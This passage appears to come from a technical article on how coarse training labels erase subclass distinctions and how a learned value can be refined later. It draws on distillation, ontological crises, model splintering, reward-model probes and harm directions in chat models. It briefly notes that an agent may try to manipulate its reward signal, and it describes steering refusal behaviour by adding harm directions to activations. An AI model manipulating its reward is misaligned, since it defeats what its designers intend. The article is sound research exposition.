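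Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing made distillation less effective. Distillation trains a small "student" network to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without label smoothing had 0.67% error and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had only 0.59% error, but its student had 0.91%. They attribute this to lost information about how much each picture resembles the other classes. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduced the tight clusters but disputed that they are harmful, because smoothing also moved similar classes further apart. That benefit applies only to classes with separate training labels, so it doesn't help distinguish buses from bicycles when both are labelled "vehicle".

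Squared error has a similar effect. It penalises the squared difference between each score and a fixed target, such as 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest, so a score of 1.5 for the correct label is as bad as 0.5. At the minimum, all training pictures with the same label have identical scores. The tighter classes these objectives produce could help explain the earlier finding, mentioned by Nguyen and Kornblith, that plain cross-entropy gave the best features for linear classifiers on new datasets.

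### Making a network invent subclasses

The poor results of distillation from tight clusters suggest a different approach, which is to make the teacher divide its classes. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, gave the teacher several outputs per coarse label and summed their probabilities, as FALCON did four years later. Because the coarse loss depends only on that sum, they added a second term:

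L_aux = (1/n) Σ_i log [ (1/n) Σ_j exp(v_i·v_j/T) ]

Here v_i is the list of scores for picture i, rescaled to have mean zero and a fixed variance, n is the number of pictures in the batch, and T is a temperature. The term is small when different pictures have dissimilar scores, so the network learns to spread the pictures over all its outputs.

They split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained a 20-layer ResNet on the two group labels. After they matched its ten outputs to the original classes as well as possible, the network identified the class of 39.3% of test pictures when trained without the extra term and 64.6% when trained with it. Guessing within the correct group would give 20%. Both results are below the 93% that Yang and colleagues reached by clustering, but each label here covered five classes instead of two.

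The invented subclasses helped train a more accurate student network. An AlexNet predicted the two labels with 89.1% accuracy when trained on those labels, 90.1% with ordinary distillation, and 91.4% with distillation from the invented subclasses. Training on the ten true labels gave about the same accuracy (91.3%) as the invented subclasses did.

### The effect on coarse accuracy

These experiments suggest that keeping subclass differences does little or no harm to a network's coarse accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the class-conditional term raised coarse accuracy from 96.5% to 98.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 78.3% on CIFAR-100, and left it at 99.4% on handwritten digits. In *Subclass Distillation*, the teacher's accuracy on the two labels was 94.3% with ordinary outputs and 94.2% with invented subclasses.

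A network can also spread out the examples within each class too much. Lee and colleagues prove that for features of length 1, the variance within classes and the variance between class means add up to at most 1. With α = 1 and many pictures, nearly all of the variance at the minimum of the loss is within classes, so the class means almost coincide. The successful mixtures give the coarse labels enough weight to keep the means apart.

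### Differences that nobody needs

An unsupervised term rewards the network for representing any difference between pictures that survives the alterations, such as the shape of a wheel or the grass in the background. In Xue and colleagues' analysis, when the features have too few dimensions to represent everything, the smallest-weight minimum of the unsupervised loss keeps the features that vary most across pictures. A prominent background can therefore displace information about the subclass, and even the class.

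One experiment tested this by adding a channel containing one random bit to the CIFAR-100 pictures. On these modified pictures, the mixed loss raised subclass accuracy from 28.1% to 35.7%, a gain of about 8 points, compared with 15 points on the original pictures. It also raised coarse accuracy from 61.1% to 63.9%, whereas the unsupervised loss alone reached only 52.3%. The irrelevant bit seems to have removed about half the subclass gain, though this compares just two experiments.

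An autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct pictures, is an even less selective way to preserve detail. Chen and colleagues found that linear probes on an ordinary autoencoder's features correctly identified only 41.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Training the autoencoder to predict the two coarse labels as well raised accuracy to 71.4%, barely above the 71.1% from cross-entropy on those labels alone. On CIFAR-100, the same combination reached 62.9%, compared with 54.2% for cross-entropy.

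More features can help, and so can alterations that disrupt the irrelevant differences. Xue and colleagues cite an experiment with digits on colourful backgrounds, in which the backgrounds could prevent the network from learning the digits, especially if the alterations left colours unchanged. But changing the colours would also discourage a network from separating subclasses that differ only in colour, such as red and green apples. Whoever chooses the alterations therefore decides which subclasses will be easy to separate later, before anyone has asked to separate them.

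## Refining a value that was learned on a coarse concept

Suppose a system manages a nature reserve's gates, feeders and traps, and it learned what to protect from pictures that people had labelled "animal" or "not an animal". Introduced mink later start eating the reserve's water voles, and the staff want the system to trap the mink but keep protecting the voles. Both are small brown mammals that live by the water, and the system learned a single value for both. Giving them different values is a refinement, because it separates subclasses that the system previously treated alike.

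One difficulty is that the features may no longer separate voles from mink. Even if they separate them perfectly, they don't contain the staff's opinion of mink.

### Ontological crises and model splintering

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described a more general version of this problem. He considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to every state in the agent's model of the world (its ontology). If the agent adopts a better model, the old function may not apply to the new states. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. A quantum model may not contain atoms as distinct objects at all, so the agent can no longer tell which states it should prefer. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

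Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world outside the agent, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it that the agent may try to manipulate.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. If U is the utility function for the old model, a map φ takes each new state s to the old states it resembles, and s gets the value U(φ(s)). To find φ, de Blanc searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. Each simulation translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back. The best pair of maps makes these predictions, and the predicted sensor readings, as accurate as possible.

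De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. The best map from ten runs matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle positions. Only the right-hand end received a utility of 1. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models.

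On the reserve, the old model has one state, "animal", and the new one has "vole" and "mink". A sensible φ maps both to "animal", so

U(φ(vole)) = U(animal) = U(φ(mink))

Translation therefore gives every new state a value, which resolves the crisis, but it gives voles and mink the same value because U never contained the distinction the staff want.

A related idea in AI alignment, model splintering, concerns goals that become ambiguous when a finer model replaces a coarse one. The ideal gas law treats all gases alike, for example, while the van der Waals equation also depends on the kind of gas. A litre of gas under standard conditions then divides into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. Let q be the map that drops the added detail. A reward R* on the finer model agrees with the old reward R if

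R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every situation e that the old model covers. Several different rewards can usually satisfy this. If all the animals in the training pictures were furry and native to the reserve, "protect furry things" and "protect native animals" fit the pictures equally well, but they disagree about mink. The reward has splintered when natural translations disagree like this about situations that the system now encounters. A system that detected the disagreement could ask people what they want, or act cautiously until they answered.

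This kind of detection works only if the training pictures contained no mink. If they did contain mink, labelled "animal", every translation consistent with the old reward assigns mink as high a value as voles. There is then no ambiguity to detect, because the staff have changed what they want.

Refinement also differs from the problem of unfamiliar inputs, where the pictures change but the categories stay the same. For example, a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may label a white cat as a dog. In refinement, the categories change, even though the reserve's cameras may be recording exactly the same scenes as before.

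### A value as a linear score

Suppose the system computes the value of a picture from its features h with a linear head:

V(h) = w·h + b

If voles and mink have identical features, then for every choice of w and b

V(h_vole) = w·h_vole + b = w·h_mink + b = V(h_mink)

A more complex head would not help, because any function gives the same output for the same input. The staff would have to change the layers that compute the features or give the head more information, for instance from an earlier layer.

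If the features differ slightly, a linear head can give the two kinds different values, but it needs large weights. Let g be the difference between the mean features of voles and mink, and suppose its length is 0.1. The old head values both kinds at 5, so w·g = 0. The staff want a value of 10 for voles and 0 for mink, so the change in the weights, Δw, must satisfy Δw·g = 10. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

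10 = Δw·g ≤ ‖Δw‖ × 0.1, and therefore ‖Δw‖ ≥ 100

The smallest possible change has length 100 and points along g. If the features of voles have a standard deviation of 0.01 in that direction, their new scores have a standard deviation of 100 × 0.01 = 1. The old head gave this direction no weight, so this noise did not affect the old value.

The noise doesn't make voles harder to tell from mink, because their scores are ten standard deviations apart, just as their features are. The next table shows how the weights and the noise depend on the gap, assuming the noise follows a bell curve and the two values must differ by 10.

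| Gap between the means | Feature noise along the gap | Smallest change in the weights | Score noise | Animals on the wrong side of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | almost none |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 3 in ten million |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 31% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 3 in ten million |

If neural collapse shrinks the gap and the noise by the same factor, as in the last row, the value becomes more sensitive to any disturbance that doesn't shrink with them. Suppose a new camera shifts all the features by 0.005 towards the vole side. With a gap of 0.1, this adds 0.5 to each score, which hardly matters. With a gap of 0.01, it adds 5, and half the mink now score closer to the value for voles.

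Large weights can also unintentionally change the values of other animals. If otters lie 0.3 further along g than voles do, the refined head's output for otters is 40, because 100 × 0.3 = 30 is added to the voles' 10. To prevent this, the staff would have to include otters in the data for the new head. Keeping otters at 5 may then require a different direction and even larger weights.

Noise matters even more if the system chooses the highest-scoring option. Among 1,000 equally good options with a score noise of 1, noise alone determines the choice, and the highest score is typically about 3.2 above the true value.

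### What a refinement requires

A successful refinement has to meet four conditions, in this order:

1. The features of the two kinds differ.
2. A head of the available type can read the difference in new pictures.
3. Someone supplies labels or values for the new subclasses.
4. The changed score governs what the system does.

Features that worked perfectly for the old value may fail the first condition. Sevetlidis shows that sufficient features need only distinguish inputs with different optimal outputs, and voles and mink had the same optimal output under the old value.

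This result also matters for values that people disagree about. Suppose the system learned its values by predicting people's ratings with a squared-error loss, for which the optimal output is the average rating. If everyone rates voles at 5, while half of people rate mink at 0 and half at 10, both kinds average 5. Sufficient features could therefore merge voles and mink, even though mink are the animals that people may later want to treat separately. Predicting the probability of each rating with a log loss would require the features to keep them apart.

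Even when the features separate the two kinds, they don't indicate which one to protect. Suppose Δw produces a head that protects voles and traps mink. Reversing the sign of Δw produces a head that separates the kinds equally well but protects mink and traps voles. Choosing between the two heads requires information from people.

The clearest clusters in the features may also divide the images in the wrong way. They could separate day from night, and they can differ from one training run to the next. A species' appearance may not reveal whether it was introduced, since that depends on its history. If the staff later want to trap every introduced species, they may have to label the species one by one.

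Some recent methods for language models separate general features from the values that people attach to them. They modify a reward model, a network that scores replies and that developers use to train a language model. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each person their own weights on a common set of features:

reward for person p = w_p · φ(request, reply)

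These methods learn shared features φ from many people's choices between replies, then freeze φ and learn only the weights w_p for a new person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) points out that this last step is ordinary logistic regression, which is stable and easy to solve. To reduce the number of choices a new user has to make, its method next presents the pair of replies for which the user's preference is most uncertain.

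Barreto and colleagues also analyse how many people to ask. Their bound on the error falls to zero as the number of raters grows, but not if the number of raters is fixed, however many ratings each person gives. For a fixed total number of ratings, the bound is lowest when each rating comes from a separately drawn person. So if opinions about mink differ, a thousand ratings from two wardens would be a poor guide to what everyone else wants.

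However, the training data in this method record who made each choice, so training encourages the network to represent differences that people disagree about. Training on the single label "animal" doesn't encourage this. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) is closer to the reserve's situation because it starts from ordinary two-way preferences. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the features of the preferred and rejected replies. Each direction becomes a possible reward, and a small set of new judgements from people determines how to combine these rewards.

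People could also give their reasons in advance. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when people compare two clips of an agent's behaviour, they determine only which clip is better, not the reward for each step. It therefore trains the reward model to predict both their preferences and the reasons they tick from a list. On the reserve, "because it is native" could be one such reason. However, somebody has to list the reasons before knowing which distinctions will matter.

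The fourth condition can fail even if the new values are right. If developers used the old score to train a separate network that chooses actions, changing the head of the value network has no immediate effect on those choices. The traps will stay closed to mink until the developers retrain the action network or connect it to the new score.

### Changing the head, the whole network or neither

Retraining only the head is the way to refine a value that takes the least compute. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested it on networks that rely on misleading cues, such as the background in Waterbirds. They froze the features and replaced the head with one fitted to a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. To use more of the data, they repeated this on ten random balanced subsets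 and averaged the resulting weights.

The table shows accuracy on the worst group. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the misleading cue. The task in CivilComments is to judge whether a comment is toxic. Group DRO trains the whole network with group labels and gives extra weight to the group doing worst.

| Task | Original network | New head only | Whole network (Group DRO) |
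|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

A new head worked about as well as training the whole network, except on MultiNLI, where it was three points worse. But it reduced average accuracy, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds. The original features evidently already contained the necessary information, but the old head gave it too little weight.

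These results are encouraging, but the relevant features helped those networks predict their training labels more than telling voles from mink would help the reserve's system predict its labels. A bird's shape helps predict whether it is a landbird or a waterbird, especially in pictures where the background is misleading. A feature that voles and mink share, such as fur, may be enough to predict "animal".

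Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues comes closer to this. They made pictures with two halves that both predicted the label. The upper half showed a 0 or a 1, and the lower half showed something harder to recognise, either a digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. They trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on these pictures. When the upper half always matched the label in training, the network relied on it completely, and on test pictures with mismatched halves it got every picture in its worst group wrong. A new head on the same network could still identify digits and clothing in the lower half with high accuracy, but not cars and trucks. If the upper half was misleading in even 1% of the training pictures, a new head could classify all three kinds of lower half almost as accurately as a network trained on the lower half alone.

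A simple feature that always suffices can therefore prevent a network from learning a complex one, as the shared-feature explanation predicts. A few training examples where the simple feature fails can be enough to change this. If the reserve's training pictures had included some non-animals that looked like voles in every respect but one, the network might have learned more about what voles look like.

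Retraining only the head also has limits on large networks. When the shape and texture in a picture conflict, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by fitting a new head to pictures without the usual textures. Training the whole network on such pictures raises it to 81.4%.

In the opposite failure, the features are adequate but the head is not. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained image networks on a series of tasks, then tested them on the earlier ones, comparing each network's own answers with those of a linear probe on its features. When the network trained on a small store of old examples alongside the new ones, the probe could still separate the old classes well, but the network's own head needed a much larger store.

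They attribute this to neural collapse. The few stored examples gather tightly around their class means, while other examples of the same classes remain more spread out. Many heads classify the stored examples perfectly, but most of these heads put the boundary in the wrong place for the other examples. The same could happen if the staff fitted a new head to a handful of vole and mink pictures from the original training set. New pictures would be safer because their features have collapsed less. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a new head worked significantly better when they fitted it to held-out pictures than when they reused training pictures.

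If the features don't separate voles from mink, the staff have to retrain the whole network or use a different one. Retraining can create the missing distinction, but it can also damage others. Lanzillotta and colleagues analyse classes that are missing from the new training data, late in training. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the mean features of such a class shrink at each step by a factor of

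1 − ηλ

With the settings they used for a ResNet on CIFAR-100 (η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001), the means would halve about every 69,000 steps. Training on voles and mink alone could therefore slowly erase what the network represents about otters and herons. Their theory also implies that including any fixed share of old examples prevents the separation between the old classes from vanishing. Hui and colleagues found that networks that were more collapsed before retraining were less accurate afterward.

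The staff may not need to retrain the features if the network learned about voles and mink before its coarse training. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that pretrained networks lost almost none of their ability to separate old classes, even with very few stored examples. Similarly, Sevetlidis found that training a wide pretrained network on family labels removed little species information.

Pretraining seems to be a weaker source of the values themselves. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tested a language model with 2.6 billion parameters that had not been trained as a reward model. A linear probe on its internal states picked the reply that a person preferred in about 61% of new pairs, and a nonlinear probe in about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. No probe could reach 100%, because people's preferences are partly unpredictable, but they were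 evidently not easy to predict from this model's internal states.

### Kinds of harm in reward models and safety classifiers

Reward models and safety classifiers are the nearest real equivalents of the reserve's system. A reward model typically applies a linear head to a language model's features, so its score has the same form as V(h). Developers train it on pairs of replies, with the loss

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

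where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss records only which reply was better. A safety classifier may similarly have one label, "harmful", for instructions on building weapons, employment scams and racial abuse.

The most direct test would be to train such a model on only the single label, freeze it, and fit a probe to distinguish kinds of harm. No published study appears to have done this, so applying the results on image classifiers to learned values is an inference. Several studies are similar enough to this test to be informative.

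Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, fitted linear probes to frozen reward models to predict ratings of harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For harmlessness, they used 12,215 training examples and 1,000 test examples. On the best model, a probe distinguished harmful from harmless replies with 90.9% accuracy, and sorted replies into harmless, slightly harmful and more harmful with 87.3% accuracy. On two other models, the two-way probe reached only 54.5%.

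The two models' equal scores are probably not a coincidence. A probe that labelled every reply "harmful" would score 54.5% if that was the share of harmful replies in the test. The other 45.5% would then be harmless, which is exactly what one of these models scored on the three-way version. So the probes had probably learned nothing from these models' features. However, each probe trained for only one pass through the data, or about 95 steps, with a very low learning rate. The harm information may have been present but too faint to find with so little training. The probes also measured how harmful a reply was, not what kind of harm it involved.

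In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs of replies chosen for safety. They then analyzed the models' activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few, more interpretable features from a large dictionary. From 16,384 features, they selected 32 that differed strongly between preferred and rejected replies and that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety. The top-ranked feature responded to harmful, explicit and discriminatory content alike. The others may be more specific, but Shi and colleagues did not test whether the features together can distinguish these kinds of content.

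If separate features did respond to separate kinds of harm, refining the value could be simple. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses ordinary preference data to build the reward score directly from sparse features. Each score can be traced to a few of these features, so a developer could in principle change the weight on one kind of harm and leave the rest alone.

A probe trained to detect one kind of harm in a chat model may only detect harm in general. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each kind of harm, and report an average accuracy of 90%. But each probe only had to separate one kind of harmful prompt from harmless prompts, and a single general harm detector could do this for all 55 kinds.

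Their other results suggest that this is largely what the probes learned. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the squared size of the 55 weight vectors. Nine of the ten highest-scoring words on a probe for weapons, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", were also among the top ten for data theft. A real test of subclasses would need probes that separate weapons from data theft, just as a probe for voles has to separate them from mink rather than from rocks.

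Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, removed the general harm direction explicitly. They studied three chat models and 11 categories of harm, with 100 pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts for each category. The difference between the average activations for the harmful and the harmless prompts gave a direction v_c for each category, and a mixed set of prompts gave a general direction v_g. They then subtracted the part of v_c that lies along v_g:

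residual = v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g

where v̂_g is v_g rescaled to length 1. The residual contains only what is specific to the category.

They added each residual to the models' activations on harmless requests and measured how often the models judged that a request could cause harm and how often they refused. Some residuals, particularly those for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence, led all three models to judge harmless requests harmful. Others had little effect, which suggests that they mainly reflected the topic.

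A larger effect on judgement did not always come with a larger effect on refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of requests that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases. The residual for illegal activity raised harmful judgements by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. A distinction can therefore strongly affect a model's judgement while hardly affecting its behaviour, and a refinement that did this would fail the fourth condition.

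Safety training does not seem to reduce all harms to a single internal category. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compared models exposed to harmful material before safety training with models that had not been. After the same safety training, harmful concepts were on average more accessible inside the exposed models, even when those models refused safely. The gap varied across eight kinds of hazard and with model size.

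These chat models learned about weapons, scams and hate speech during pretraining, before anyone trained them to refuse. They are therefore evidence about features that survive from pretraining, but they can't show whether a single label for harm would teach a network to distinguish different kinds of harm.

Park and colleagues also found that a category-specific change can have a more general effect in later layers. Each residual was perpendicular to the general harm direction in the layer where they added it, but in later layers most residuals moved the activations towards general harm more than random perpendicular directions did. Changing an early layer to lower the value of mink could therefore also change how later layers value animals in general, so the values of voles and otters would need checking afterwards.
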